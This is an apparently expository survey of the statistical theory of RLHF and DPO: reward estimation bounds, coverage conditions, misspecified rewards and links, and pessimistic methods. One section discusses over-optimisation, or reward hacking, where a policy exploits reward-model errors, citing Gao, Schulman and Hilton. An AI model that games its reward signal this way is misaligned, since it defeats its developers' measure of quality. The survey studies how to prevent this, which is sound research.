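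A simpler argument improves on this. On any prompt, such a policy loses at most twice the largest error among the estimated rewards, so the power is at least 1/2 even without the margin condition. With the condition, wrong choices that lose less than some threshold t in reward happen only on prompts where the top two rewards are close, which are rare, and larger losses require an error of at least t/2. Balancing the two cases gives a power of 1/(2 − a). A clear margin can therefore reduce the lost reward from proportional to the reward error to nearly proportional to its square, which is a smaller benefit than raising the power from 1/3 to 1.

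Clear preferences also weaken the guarantee, because the theorem's constant grows with the size of the rewards. Identifying the best response requires different data from measuring how much better it is than the others.

### Counting reward functions instead

Another approach uses no derivatives and instead counts the reward functions the learner has to choose between. Suppose one of N candidates is the true reward function. A candidate whose predictions differ from the truth by ε on average can still fit n data points better than the true one by luck, with probability roughly e^(−nε²). The chance that any of the N candidates does so is at most N times as large, and becomes small once n exceeds (log N)/ε². The error is therefore of order √((log N)/n).

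For an infinite class, N becomes the covering number, the smallest number of functions such that every function in the class is within a chosen distance of one of them. A linear reward with d weights has a covering number of at most (1 + 2LB/ε)^d at distance ε, where L is an upper bound on the length of the feature vectors. The logarithm of this number is proportional to d, so the bound again scales as √(d/n), up to a logarithmic factor. This approach works even with redundant parameters, because two parameter vectors that give the same rewards count as one function. It can also bound prediction errors when the data don't determine every parameter.

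Guoxi Chen and colleagues criticise bounds of this kind, including one by Zhan and colleagues from 2023, because the complexity of the class may be unknown and limiting it may exclude the true reward. They describe their own theorem as free of complexity restrictions, but its assumptions implicitly limit complexity too. A ball of radius B in d dimensions, together with a gradient of at most b₁, implies a covering number of at most (1 + 2b₁B/ε)^d.

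Counting parameters still gives a limit too large to be useful for large networks. With a billion parameters and b₁B/ε = 100, this limit on log N is about 5 billion, thousands of times the number of comparisons in the InstructGPT data. Getting a useful bound would require showing that training effectively searches a much smaller class.

### When the true reward is outside the class

All the bounds that go to zero for a fixed class assume realizability, meaning that the true reward lies in the class. Guoxi Chen and colleagues leave open what happens without this assumption. Luo and colleagues allow the true reward to lie outside the class, but their error goes to zero only because the network grows with the data. With a network of fixed size, the approximation error remains.

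An example shows how this can mislead a learner. Suppose three responses have lengths 0, 1 and 2 and true rewards 0, 1 and 0, so labelers like the middle length best. The learner assumes that reward is a constant times length. If 90% of the comparisons are between lengths 0 and 1 and the rest are between 1 and 2, the longer response wins 68% of the time and the fitted constant approaches 0.78. The learned policy then picks length 2, for a gap of 1. If the proportions are reversed, the constant approaches −0.78 and the policy picks length 0, again for a gap of 1.

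More data only concentrate the estimate more tightly around the wrong constant. The labelers' preferences are the same in both cases, and every response appears in the data, but the mix of pairs determines which mistake the policy makes. Under realizability, the mix would affect how fast the estimate converges but not its limit.

### When the link is unknown

If the learner doesn't know the link, it cannot write down the likelihood, so the usual way of fitting a reward model is unavailable. Zhang and Ying (2025), in *Sign-SZPO*, avoid the problem by training the policy without a reward model. Their method repeats four steps:

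1. Change all the policy's parameters slightly in a random direction.
2. Collect outputs from the old and the changed policy.
3. Ask labelers which outputs are better, and take a majority vote.
4. Move the parameters in the random direction if the changed policy wins, and in the opposite direction if it loses.

The earlier *Zeroth-Order Policy Gradient for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback without Reward Inference* (2024) also compares a policy with a changed copy, but uses a known link function to estimate how much better one is than the other. Zhang and Ying need to know only which is better. They assume that the link function is symmetric, increasing and smooth, with a positive slope at 0, and that the policy's value is smooth in the policy's parameters.

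Their guarantee is that the method approaches a stationary point, where small changes to the parameters no longer improve the policy much. This is weaker than a bound on the suboptimality gap, because a stationary point can be far from the best policy. With N votes per update, one term of their bound is proportional to √d / N^(1/4), where d is now the number of policy parameters, so halving this term takes 16 times as many votes.

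Majority votes can also favour the worse policy. In an example by Zhang and Ying, one policy always earns a reward of 1. The other earns 2 with probability ε, and otherwise earns 5 a fifth of the time and 0 the rest. With ε = 0.2, the second policy is better, with an average reward of 1.2. But labelers who always choose the higher reward prefer its output only 36% of the time, and Bradley–Terry labelers 48% of the time, so extra votes make the wrong verdict more certain. A learner who knew the link function could convert the choice frequencies for each pair of outputs into reward differences and average those instead. Zhang and Ying reduce the problem by asking labelers to compare the average quality of whole batches, although they concede that people may do this poorly when batches are large.

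Zhang and Ying tested the method on two simulated robots, with preferences generated from either a logistic or a linear link. The earlier method, which always assumed a logistic link, scored 22% lower on one robot and 8% lower on the other when the true link was linear. The sign-based method scored 3% and 2% lower. A standard reward model did badly on both robots even with the correct link, so the experiment provides little evidence of how much a wrong link harms RLHF with a reward model. In the published version, they describe the tests as a proof of concept, not as validation with people.

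Kallus (2025), in *Semiparametric Preference Optimization*, shows that the link can often be learned from comparisons. Suppose A beats B 73% of the time and B beats C 73% of the time. Whatever the link, the reward difference between A and C is twice that between A and B, so the rate at which A beats C gives the link's value at twice the original difference. Enough overlapping comparisons of this kind determine reward differences up to a single scale factor.

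The scale of the rewards doesn't matter if the developer limits the policy's KL divergence from the reference policy instead of fixing the penalty weight β, because doubling all rewards doesn't change the best policy within that limit. Kallus therefore searches directly over policies. The ratio of a policy's probabilities to those of the reference policy implies a reward. One version of the method fits the best increasing link for each candidate policy and keeps the policy that best explains the choices. Kallus proves that this version converges to the best policy, but gives convergence rates only for two other versions.

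These results still assume realizability, but now for the policy, meaning that the best policy must be among the candidates. The theorem that turns accurate rewards into an accurate policy also assumes that the reference policy gives every response at least some fixed minimum probability. For long texts that minimum is extremely small, and the theorem's constant depends on it in an unspecified way. Kallus assumes one link for all comparisons, as do Zhang and Ying, and this assumption can fail when labelers with different preferences contribute to the same dataset.

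## Coverage: which responses the comparisons must include

A reward model learns from the responses that labelers compared, but the trained policy may mostly give other responses. Coverage measures how well accuracy on the compared responses carries over to the responses a policy gives. Most papers assume that both responses in each pair come from the reference policy π_ref. If they come from another distribution, that distribution replaces π_ref in the definitions below.

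### How errors grow when the policy changes

Let e(x, y) be the error in the estimated reward. The density ratio π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x) is how many times more often the policy π gives a response than the reference policy does. Reweighting the reference policy's responses by this ratio gives the average error under π, and the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality then gives

|E_π[e]| ≤ √(C^π) · √(E_ref[e²]), where C^π = E_π[π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)].

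Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2024), in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, measure coverage with C^π, which is 1 for the reference policy and grows as π favours responses that the reference policy rarely gives. In the earlier example, the reference policy gave response A 90% of the time and B 10%. For a policy that always gives B, C^π is 10, so a root-mean-square error of 0.1 on the data can become an average error of 0.32 if the whole error falls on B.

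### From global coverage to coverage of one policy

Theorems differ in which policies the data must cover.

- Global coverage requires a constant C_glo such that the density ratio is at most C_glo for every policy, prompt and response.
- KL-ball coverage requires this only of policies whose average KL divergence from the reference policy is at most some radius ε. Its constant, C_ε, depends on the radius.
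- Single-policy coverage requires it only of one target policy, usually the best one. Some papers bound the target's largest density ratio, and others bound the average ratio C^π, which is never larger.

In the example with A and B, the target is the best penalised policy at β = 1, which gives B 23% of the time.

| Condition | Constant |
|---|---|
| Global coverage | 10 |
| KL-ball coverage with radius 0.51 | 5 |
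| Single-policy coverage, largest ratio | 2.3 |
| Single-policy coverage, average ratio | 1.2 |

Global coverage implies the other conditions. KL-ball coverage implies single-policy coverage only if the target policy lies inside the ball. The policy that always gives B has a KL divergence of 2.3, so a ball of radius 0.51 does not contain it.

Global coverage is an extremely strong requirement when responses are text. It must hold for every policy, including policies that always give the same response, so the reference policy must give every response a probability of at least 1/C_glo, as *Theoretical Analysis of KL-regularized RLHF with Multiple Reference Models* (2025) points out. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10^249 texts of 53 tokens, so C_glo is at least 10^249.

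For text, KL-ball coverage is nearly as strong a condition, although it sounds much milder. A policy can copy the reference policy 99.8% of the time and otherwise give one particular text whose reference probability is 10^−249. Its KL divergence is then only about 1, but its density ratio on that text is about 10^246. Song, Swamy and colleagues (2024) use this condition to analyse RLHF in *The Importance of Online Data*. They note that C_ε is always finite but can be exponentially large, so they have to assume that it is reasonably small.

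### Comparisons need a baseline

These definitions come from reinforcement learning with observed rewards. But comparisons reveal only reward differences, so coverage of a target must mean that the data determine how much better the target is than some baseline.

With linear rewards, Zhu and colleagues express this through features instead of density ratios. Their coefficient for a target policy π* is

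‖(Σ + λI)^(−1/2) · (E[φ(x, π*(x))] − v)‖,

where Σ is the covariance of the feature differences in the compared pairs and v is a reference vector that the learner chooses. The coefficient is the largest possible error in the target's average reward, measured relative to v, for each unit of error on the data. In the earlier dataset with 990 comparisons about length and 10 about politeness, a target that is one unit longer than the baseline has a coefficient of about 1. One that is a unit more polite has a coefficient of 10.

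Zhu and colleagues show why v is needed with one prompt and two responses, whose features are (1, 1) and (1, 0). Every comparison has the feature difference (0, 1) or (0, −1), so Σ has a single nonzero entry, a 1 for the second feature. Suppose the target gives the first response. Without a reference vector (v = 0), its coefficient is

√(1/λ + 1/(1 + λ)),

which is about 10 at λ = 0.01, 100 at λ = 0.0001, and unbounded as λ goes to 0. The whole problem comes from the first feature, whose weight no comparison reveals. But both responses have the same value of that feature, so its weight has no bearing on which is better. Setting v = (1, 0), the features of the other response, leaves (0, 1), and the coefficient becomes 1/√(1 + λ), which is never more than 1. Subtracting v changes every policy's value by the same amount and so leaves their order unchanged. As a rule of thumb, Zhu and colleagues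 suggest the feature vector that appears most often in the data.

*Provable Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Zhan, Uehara and colleagues, 2023) extends the idea to rewards of any form. Its baseline is a distribution of responses instead of a vector. For each candidate reward, the paper divides the average error in the reward difference between target and baseline by the root-mean-square error in the reward difference on the compared pairs. The coefficient is the largest such ratio. If the baseline is the distribution of one of the two compared responses, as the paper recommends, the coefficient is at most the square root of the largest ratio of the target's density to the density of the other response's distribution. The paper also proves lower bounds showing that a condition of this kind is necessary.

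The coefficient multiplies the error. Zhu and colleagues prove that if the coefficient (computed with v = 0) can be as large as Λ, where Λ is at least 2, and n is large enough, then every method has a gap of at least a constant times Λ√(d/n) on some problem. Doubling the coefficient therefore requires four times as many comparisons to keep the same worst-case gap.

### Responses that labelers never saw

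Feature coverage can hold even when density ratios are infinite. Song and colleagues give an example with three responses whose features are (1, 0), (1/2, 1/2) and (0, 1), where labelers compare only the first two. The example is meant to show that a policy can correctly learn to favour the unseen third response. Their printed weights, (10, 1), make that response the worst, but the argument works with (1, 10), which gives rewards of 1, 5.5 and 10.

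The comparisons show that the second response is 4.5 better than the first. Going from the second to the third changes the features by the same amount, so the third must be another 4.5 better. With the second response as the baseline, the third has a feature coefficient of 1, but its density ratio is infinite because it never appears in the data.

In a simulation with 100 responses and 16 features, Song and colleagues generated 10,000 comparisons among the first 50 responses. Training raised the probability of the best response, which was not among those 50. They then gave each of 500 responses a separate reward, so that comparing some responses provided no information about the rest. Training raised the average probability of the unseen responses without any evidence that they were good.

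This extrapolation depends entirely on realizability. In the earlier example where labelers preferred a middle length, feature coverage was also perfect, but the learned policy picked the wrong length.

### What DPO needs and what RLHF needs

Direct preference optimization (DPO), introduced by Rafailov and colleagues, trains the policy on the comparisons without a separate reward model. It rearranges the formula for the best penalised policy to write the reward in terms of the policy, as β log(π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)) plus a constant for each prompt. The loss is the negative log-likelihood of the comparisons under this implied reward. DPO is the best-known offline contrastive method. Such methods learn by contrasting the winner and loser of each recorded pair and never sample from the policy they are training.

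Song and colleagues prove that RLHF and DPO need different coverage, although the two methods have the same ideal solution and some early work treated them as equivalent. They call RLHF "online" because it draws responses from the current policy and scores them with the reward model, but it collects no new comparisons.

Their counterexample has one prompt and three responses. Suppose the reference policy gives the first two equally often and never gives the third. With true rewards of 1 and 0 for the first two and β = 1, the best penalised policy gives them 73% and 27% of the time. Another policy gives the three responses 66%, 24% and 10% of the time. Its implied rewards are off by only about 0.1 on each of the first two responses, so it counts as accurate on the data. But because it sometimes gives the third response, which the reference policy never does, its KL divergence is infinite and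 its penalised value is −∞.

More comparisons of the first two responses do not help. The DPO loss depends only on the ratio between their probabilities, relative to the reference policy, and that ratio is 2.72 for both policies. A policy that gives the third response 99% of the time and splits the remaining 1% in the same ratio fits the data equally well. Song and colleagues prove a similar result for another contrastive method, Identity Preference Optimization (IPO). These results show that a bad policy can fit the data, but not that training will produce one.

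This example violates the condition that the reference policy gives every response a positive probability. Language models usually satisfy that condition, but some of the probabilities can be so small that C_glo is very large. If the third response had probability one in a million, a dataset of 10,000 comparisons would have a 98% chance of missing it. The policy that gives this response 99% of the time would still fit such data, and its KL divergence from the reference policy would be 13.6 instead of infinite.

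Under global coverage, Song and colleagues prove that DPO's penalised gap is at most of order C_glo · √ε_dpo, where ε_dpo is the mean squared error of the implied reward on the reference policy's responses. The proof has two steps:

1. The learned policy is optimal for its own implied reward. Its gap is therefore at most the average error in the reward difference between a response from the best policy and one from the learned policy.
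2. Such a pair is at most C_glo² times as likely under these two policies as under the reference policy, so the root-mean-square error grows by a factor of at most C_glo.

The argument requires coverage of both the learned policy and the best one. The learned policy isn't known in advance, so the theorem assumes coverage of every policy. Pessimism, which means evaluating each policy by its lowest plausible value, removes the need to cover the learned policy.

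For RLHF, the same argument works with C_ε in place of C_glo, because the KL penalty limits how far the learned policy can move. The argument also assumes that the learned reward is at most R′ in absolute value for every response, including those absent from the data. The KL divergence of the RLHF policy is then at most 2R′/β, which sets the radius of the ball.

### Why the learned reward must be bounded

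Without this bound, RLHF can fail much as DPO does. Suppose again that the third response has reference probability one in a million, and that the reward model, which was not trained on this response, gives it a score of 14. At β = 1, its weight grows by a factor of e^14, or 1.2 million, and the policy produces it 39% of the time. If developers clip scores to between −1 and 1, no response's probability can grow by more than a factor of e², or 7.4, and the third response remains very rare.

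Song and colleagues argue that assuming a bounded reward is reasonable because developers commonly clip or normalise rewards during reinforcement learning. DPO's implied reward, by contrast, is bounded only if something limits the policy's density ratios. The difference in coverage requirements between the two methods therefore comes as much from bounding the reward as from sampling the current policy.

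The bounded reward also limits the density ratio of the exact RLHF solution to e^(2R′/β) on every response, so the theorem's KL-ball condition is unnecessary. But this limit grows quickly as β falls. With R′ = 1, it is 7.4 at β = 1 and 485 million at β = 0.1, which is enough for a one-in-a-million response to dominate.

Song and colleagues also tested a fix for DPO, Hybrid Preference Optimization (HyPO), which adds a KL penalty measured on fresh, unlabelled samples from the current policy. On a summarisation task with a 2.8-billion-parameter model, HyPO lowered the KL divergence from 69 to 49 and raised the win rate, as judged by GPT-4, from 44% to 50.5%. This fits the theory, but HyPO still had a lower win rate than full RLHF, and Song and colleagues acknowledge that their theory may not explain all of RLHF's advantage.

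### What later work changed

Huang and colleagues showed that an offline method can work without global coverage. Their χPO keeps DPO's loss but replaces log z with z + log z, where z is the density ratio, and clips the implied reward differences. At β = 1, raising a response's probability from one in a million to 99% corresponds to an implied reward of about 14 under DPO and almost a million under χPO. As a result, with rewards between 0 and R, the best policy under the χPO penalty has density ratios of at most about 1 + R/β, compared with e^(R/β) under the KL penalty. For R = 1 and β = 0.1, these limits are 11 and about 22,000.

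For N candidate policies, χPO's unpenalised gap relative to any target policy π* is at most of order

V · e^(2R) · √(C^π* · log(N/δ) / n),

where V bounds the implied reward differences. The learned policy thus competes with any policy that the data cover well. To get this rate, though, the developer must choose β using C^π*, which is unknown. A choice that ignores it replaces √(C^π*) with C^π*, so a target with a coefficient of 100 costs a factor of 100 instead of 10. The result also needs Bradley–Terry preferences. Huang and colleagues prove that if preferences need not come from a reward, and the aim is a policy that no other policy beats, covering one policy is not enough.

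Song and colleagues conjectured that single-policy coverage is not enough for RLHF with a KL penalty, because the density ratio can be huge even when the KL divergence is small. Wu and colleagues have since shown that, with rewards between 0 and 1 and compared responses drawn from the reference policy, the penalised gap shrinks like 1/n for a fixed β, without pessimism or any further coverage condition. *On the Optimal Sample Complexity of Offline Multi-Armed Bandits with KL Regularization* (Ji, Di and colleagues, 2026) compares this result with others and notes that its bound includes a factor of e^(1/β), which is about 22,000 at β = 0.1. Pessimism with single-policy coverage avoids this factor, at least in the setting Ji and colleagues study, where the learner observes noisy rewards instead of comparisons.

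*Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (2025) shows that global coverage is not always enough for DPO when policies have too few parameters to represent the best one. Even with unlimited comparisons and exact optimisation, DPO can then produce a policy with lower true reward than the one it started from, depending on how often each pair appears in the data. This doesn't contradict Song and colleagues' theorem, which assumes that the implied reward is accurate, and a restricted class of policies may make that impossible.

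### Whether coverage can be checked

A developer cannot compute the coverage of the best policy without knowing that policy, but can estimate a lower bound on C^π for any policy π that can be sampled. The developer samples texts from π, computes each text's probability under both models, and averages the logarithm of the density ratio to estimate the KL divergence. By Jensen's inequality, C^π is at least e^KL. Estimating C^π directly by averaging the ratios is less reliable, because a few extremely rare texts can dominate the average.

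This lower bound is enormous in practice. The KL divergence of 69 in Song and colleagues' DPO experiment implies a C^π of at least 10^30 relative to the reference policy, and HyPO's 49 implies at least 10^21. If the 92,900 training comparisons had come from the reference policy, √(C^π/n) for the DPO policy would be at least about 3 trillion. A bound of that size is useless, yet the trained models wrote reasonable summaries. Density ratios don't account for similarity between texts, so they cannot explain this success. The reward model must be generalising from the texts in the data to similar ones.

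Feature coverage is easier to check. The dataset determines Σ, and samples from a policy give its average features, so a developer can compute Zhu and colleagues' coefficient for any candidate policy. If the coefficient is large, it shows a direction in which labelers need to compare more responses. A small value is reassuring only if the reward is linear in those features and the features stay fixed during training.

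### The feature coverage condition of 2026

*Towards a Theoretical Understanding to the Generalization of RLHF* uses the term "feature coverage" for a different condition. The paper assumes that the learner observes the true reward of any response, so the condition concerns which prompts are in the training set, not which responses labelers compared. Let V be the covariance matrix of the features across the policy's responses to a prompt, averaged over the n training prompts. The condition is that the feature vector of every prompt and response is the sum of a vector in V's column space and a remainder whose length is at most a constant times 1/n.

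This condition replaces the stricter assumption that the expected covariance is positive in every direction, under which enough prompts identify the true weights exactly. The weaker condition allows some directions to remain unexplored if they hardly matter for any response, and it is enough for the paper's bound of order 1/√n on the gap. A direction counts as covered even if the features vary only slightly along it, but the bound's constant is then large.

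The condition can fail because of a feature that has no effect on which response is better, the same problem that led Zhu and colleagues to introduce a reference vector. If the only responses have features (1, 1) and (1, 0), the first feature never varies, so V contains nothing in that direction and the remainder has length 1 however many prompts the learner sees. Applying the condition to differences between responses to the same prompt would remove this problem.

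A further assumption, that the responses to each prompt have linearly independent feature vectors, limits its use for language models. A prompt can then have at most d possible responses. With d = 4,096 features, the limit is 4,096 responses, fewer than the number of single tokens in a typical vocabulary.

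## From an accurate reward model to a good policy

A coverage coefficient limits the error in a policy's estimated average reward if the policy is chosen before seeing the data. Training instead uses the data to find the policy with the highest estimated reward, so it favours responses whose rewards the model overestimates.

Suppose one response has a true reward of 1, which the reward model estimates correctly, and 1,000 others have a true reward of 0. The others make up 1% of the data in total, and their estimates have independent, normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 0.5. The root-mean-square error on the data is only 0.05, but the highest of the 1,000 estimates is about 1.6 on average. The greedy policy, which always gives the response with the highest estimated reward, will therefore almost certainly give one whose true reward is 0.

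This problem is called over-optimisation or reward hacking. Zhu and colleagues link their theory to experiments in which Gao, Schulman and Hilton saw the true reward rise and then fall as they trained a policy against a reward model.

### Why accuracy on the data is not enough

Write J for a policy's true value and Ĵ for its estimated value. The gap between the best policy π* and the learned policy π̂ is

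[J(π*) − Ĵ(π*)] + [Ĵ(π*) − Ĵ(π̂)] + [Ĵ(π̂) − J(π̂)].

The greedy policy π̂ maximises Ĵ, so Ĵ(π*) − Ĵ(π̂) is never positive. Coverage of the best policy bounds J(π*) − Ĵ(π*), but not Ĵ(π̂) − J(π̂), the amount by which the reward model overestimates the value of the greedy policy.

The greedy policy is safe when the data cover everything it might choose. Guoxi Chen and colleagues bound its gap by 2b₁/√α times the parameter error, where b₁ limits the reward's gradient and α is the smallest eigenvalue of the data covariance. The bound is useful only if comparisons are informative about every parameter. Zhan and colleagues also analyse a greedy method, for comparisons of single actions. They need the data to cover every available action, and their bound grows with the number of actions.

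Zhu and colleagues prove that without such coverage the greedy policy can fail however large the dataset is. Their example has one prompt, four responses and true weights θ* = (−1, 0.1, 0.9). Of the n comparisons, n − 1 are between a₁ and a₂, and one is between a₂ and a₃. None includes a₄, the best response, but the features imply that a₄ beats a₃ by exactly as much as a₁ beats a₂.

| Response | Features | True reward | Estimated reward if a₂ beats a₃ |
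|---|---|---|---|
| a₁ | (1, 1, 0) | −0.9 | 1.46 |
| a₂ | (1, 0, 0) | −1 | 1.36 |
| a₃ | (0, 0, 0) | 0 | 0 |
| a₄ | (0, 1, 0) | 0.1 | 0.1 |

Only the single comparison of a₂ with a₃ provides information about the first weight. The worse response, a₂, wins that comparison with probability 27%. If it does, the likelihood keeps rising with the first weight until the weights reach the learner's length limit of 2. The estimates in the table are typical of a large n. The greedy policy picks a₁, which gives a gap of 1.

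The theorem states that the expected gap is at least 0.1 for every n above 1. The published proof also requires a₂ to win at least 45% of its comparisons with a₁, which it justifies only for n above 500, but the bound holds without this requirement. Whenever the first estimated weight is positive, a₁ scores above a₄ and a₂ above a₃, so the greedy policy picks a₁ or a₂ and loses at least 1. After a misleading comparison, that weight can be zero or negative only if a₁ wins so many of its comparisons with a₂ that the limit on the length of the weights forces the first weight down. This requires at least six comparisons between a₁ and a₂. With exactly six, a₁ must win them all, which has a probability of about 2%, and with more than six the probability is lower. The expected gap is therefore at least 0.26 for every n above 1.

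### Pessimism step by step

Zhu and colleagues' remedy is pessimistic MLE, which works as follows:

1. Compute the MLE θ̂.
2. Form a confidence set of all weight vectors θ, no longer than B, for which ‖θ̂ − θ‖_(Σ+λI) is at most f. The radius f is the earlier bound on the error of the MLE, so the set contains θ* with probability at least 1 − δ.
3. For each policy, find the lowest average reward that any θ in the set gives it, measured relative to the reference vector v.
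4. Choose the policy for which this worst-case value is highest.

Step 3 has a closed form. Let u be the policy's average feature vector minus v. The policy's estimated value is θ̂ · u. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, moving θ a distance f away from θ̂ lowers the value by at most f · ‖(Σ + λI)^(−1/2) u‖, and some direction achieves this. The worst-case value is therefore

θ̂ · u − f · ‖(Σ + λI)^(−1/2) u‖.

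The formula ignores the limit B, which makes it slightly more conservative than step 3. The norm in the formula is the policy's coverage coefficient, so the method subtracts a larger penalty for uncertainty when coverage is worse.

In the four-response example, take n = 10,000, λ = 0, v = (0, 0, 0) and, for illustration, f = 0.05. The coefficient is about 100 for a₁ and a₂, whose rewards depend on the first weight, and about 1 for a₄. Multiplying by f gives penalties of about 5 for a₁ and a₂ and 0.05 for a₄. After the misleading comparison, the worst-case values are −3.54 for a₁, −3.64 for a₂, 0 for a₃ and 0.05 for a₄, so the pessimistic policy picks a₄, the best response. As n grows, the penalty on a₁ and a₂ stays near 5 because still only one comparison involves their first feature, while the penalty on a₄ shrinks like 1/√n.

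### The bound and its limits

The proof of the guarantee uses the same three differences as before, with the worst-case value in place of Ĵ. If the confidence set contains θ*, the worst-case value of any policy is at most its true value, so the method cannot overrate the policy it picks. The middle difference is again at most 0, because the learned policy has the highest worst-case value. This leaves the amount by which the method underrates the best policy. Both θ* and the worst θ in the set are within f of θ̂, so this amount is at most 2f times the best policy's coverage coefficient. Zhu and colleagues' Theorem 3.2 follows, with the 2 absorbed into the constant:

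gap ≤ C · √((d + log(1/δ))/(γ²n) + λB²) · ‖(Σ + λI)^(−1/2) (E[φ(x, π*(x))] − v)‖.

The bound is the estimation error times the coverage coefficient of the best policy, and it doesn't depend on how well the data cover any other policy. In the earlier dataset with 990 comparisons about length and 10 about politeness, suppose the radius is 0.1. The gap is then at most about 0.2 if the best policy differs from the baseline by one unit of length, and at most 2 if it differs by one unit of politeness. The same argument works with any other policy in place of π*, so even if the data cover the best policy badly, the learned policy is still guaranteed to do nearly as well as any policy they cover well.

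Zhu and colleagues show that the dependence on coverage is unavoidable by proving a lower bound of a constant times Λ√(d/n) when the coefficient can be as large as Λ. Their construction has d/3 prompts with three responses each. On every prompt, the first response is either slightly better or slightly worse than the second, and only a fraction 2/Λ² of the comparisons (2% at Λ = 10) include the first response. The learner has too few of these comparisons to tell which of the two is better, so it chooses wrongly on a constant fraction of prompts.

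The upper and lower bounds match in d, n and Λ. If the constant were 1, reaching a gap of 0.1 with d = 4,096 and Λ = 10 would take about 41 million comparisons. The bounds differ in the factor 1/γ, which grows exponentially with the size of the rewards, because the lower-bound construction uses only small rewards.

### How the baseline decides the outcome

Whether pessimism succeeds in the four-response example depends on the choice of v. Changing v changes the penalties but not the order of the estimated values. As a rule of thumb, Zhu and colleagues suggest using the most common feature vector in the data, which here belongs to a₂.

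| Response | Worst-case value relative to a₃ | Worst-case value relative to a₂ |
|---|---|---|
| a₁ | −3.54 | 0.05 |
| a₂ | −3.64 | 0 |
| a₃ | 0 | −6.36 |
| a₄ | 0.05 | −6.26 |

With a₂ as the baseline, the pessimistic policy picks a₁ and loses 1, even if the rare comparison comes out correctly. It therefore does worse than the greedy policy, which chooses correctly most of the time. The theorem still holds, but the coefficient of a₄ is now about 100 and grows like √n, so the bound does not shrink as n increases.

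The data show that a₁ beats a₂ and, through the shared feature, that a₄ beats a₃, but they provide almost no evidence about which of these pairs is better. If the first weight were 1 instead of −1, a₁ would be the best response, and the same 10,000 outcomes could easily occur. A pessimistic learner with a₃ as its baseline would then pick a₄ and lose 1. Such a learner favors responses whose rewards relative to the baseline can be estimated well from the data, rather than betting on one noisy comparison. This works well when the best policy chooses among those responses. Guoxi Chen and colleagues warn that pessimism may give no useful guarantee even when rewards are linear.

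### General rewards and whole trajectories

Zhan and colleagues extend pessimism to any class of rewards and to decisions with several steps. Labelers compare trajectories, which are complete sequences of states and actions, and the reward can depend on the whole sequence. Their method, FREEHAND, uses a confidence set of all rewards whose log-likelihood is within ζ of the maximum, since there is no covariance matrix to define the set. It then measures each policy's value relative to a baseline distribution of trajectories and chooses the policy with the highest worst-case value over the set.

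The margin follows from Markov's inequality. Under the true choice probabilities, the likelihood of any wrong candidate divided by the likelihood of the truth averages 1, so this ratio exceeds N/δ with probability at most δ/N. With N candidates, the chance that any of them has a log-likelihood more than log(N/δ) above the truth's is therefore at most δ. For 1,000 candidates and δ = 5%, a margin of 9.9 is enough. For infinite classes, Zhan and colleagues replace N with a bracketing number, which is similar to a covering number.

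Every reward in the set predicts choices almost as well as the true one, so it also gives nearly correct reward differences on the compared pairs, up to the factor κ, which is 1 over the smallest slope of the link. The argument then proceeds as in the linear case, and the gap is at most

√(c · Λ² · κ² · log(N/δ) / n),

where c is a constant and Λ is now Zhan and colleagues' coverage coefficient of the target policy. For linear rewards this recovers Zhu and colleagues' result up to logarithmic factors. If the target is the baseline itself, Λ is 0, so with high probability the learned policy is at least as good as the baseline. Zhan and colleagues therefore recommend a baseline drawn from the data. In the four-response example, that would only guarantee a policy about as good as a₁ and a₂.

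In reinforcement learning with observed rewards, it is usually enough for the data to cover each step of the best policy. Zhan and colleagues prove that this is not enough when labelers compare whole trajectories. In a text version of their counterexample, each response has two paragraphs, each formal or informal. Only the first paragraph is formal in half the recorded responses, and only the second is formal in the other half. Labelers might value each formal paragraph at 1 and each informal one at 0, or the reverse.

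Either way, every recorded response has reward 1, so labelers choose between them at random, and no number of such comparisons can show which style they prefer. The best response, with both paragraphs in the preferred style, has reward 2. Any policy's gaps from the best reward under the two possible reward functions add up to 2, so at least one gap is 1 or more. The data cover each step of the best policy well, since each style appears half the time in each position, but they never include its complete response. Pessimism cannot reveal which style labelers prefer, but comparing a fully formal response with a mixed one would.

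### Replacing the confidence set

The main practical objection is that nobody can compute these confidence sets for a large network. With fixed features, the closed form is manageable, since the covariance matrix has about 17 million entries for d = 4,096. If the network's features change during training, step 3 would require searching, for every candidate policy, through all networks that fit the data almost equally well. Zhan and colleagues concede that their optimisation is computationally hard in general.

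Even in the linear case, the radius f can be too large to be useful. With d = 4,096, LB = 5, the safe exponent 2LB in γ, a constant of 1 and 1.2 million comparisons, f is more than 1,000. The penalty then outweighs any possible gain in estimated reward, so the best worst-case policy stays as close to the baseline as it can. A developer would have to choose a smaller radius by trial and error, and the guarantee would no longer apply.

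Zhu and colleagues reply that heuristics can approximate pessimism, and they count the penalty that kept InstructGPT near its starting policy among them. Later papers prove guarantees for some substitutes. (What a KL penalty alone achieves, including its faster rates, is a separate matter.)

**An imitation loss.** Zhan and colleagues suggest replacing the confidence set with a price for fitting the data badly, but give no guarantee for this version. Liu, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *Provably Mitigating Overoptimization in RLHF*, prove one for a similar objective. Their policy maximises its value against the reward r that minimises

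w · (E_π[r] − E_base[r] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)) + the average negative log-likelihood of r,

where E_base is the average over baseline responses and w is a small weight. An adversary can lower the policy's reward, but pays for it in likelihood. For rewards between 0 and R, the unpenalised gap relative to a target policy is at most of order

[(1 + e^R)² · (Λ² + 1) · √(log(N/δ)) + KL(target ‖ π_ref)] / √n.

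The coefficient appears as Λ² instead of Λ because w does not depend on it. A target with a coefficient of 10 therefore worsens the bound by a factor of about 100.

This objective becomes much simpler if the order of maximising and minimising can be swapped. For a fixed reward, the best policy is the exact penalised solution. Substituting it leaves the DPO loss plus wβ times the average of −log π(y | x) over baseline responses. The second term is the ordinary loss for imitating example responses. If the baseline is the preferred responses in the data, the method amounts to running DPO while also training the model to imitate those responses.

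Liu and colleagues illustrate the effect with three responses and a single comparison, in which a beats b. DPO drives the probability of b to 0 but is indifferent between a and the unseen response c. Adding a loss for imitating a makes the policy favor a over c. The theory gives this imitation loss only a small weight. With 1,000 candidate rewards between 0 and 1 and δ = 5%, it has about the weight of one comparison, however large n is, so it mainly affects the choice between policies that fit the data almost equally well.

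The swap requires the reward class to be convex or nearly so. Linear rewards satisfy this, but networks of a fixed size generally do not. In *Reward-Augmented Data Enhances Direct Preference Alignment of LLMs*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025) prove a similar 1/√n bound for policies that learn to produce responses of a requested score. A judge model supplies the scores, so the bound applies to quality as measured by that judge.

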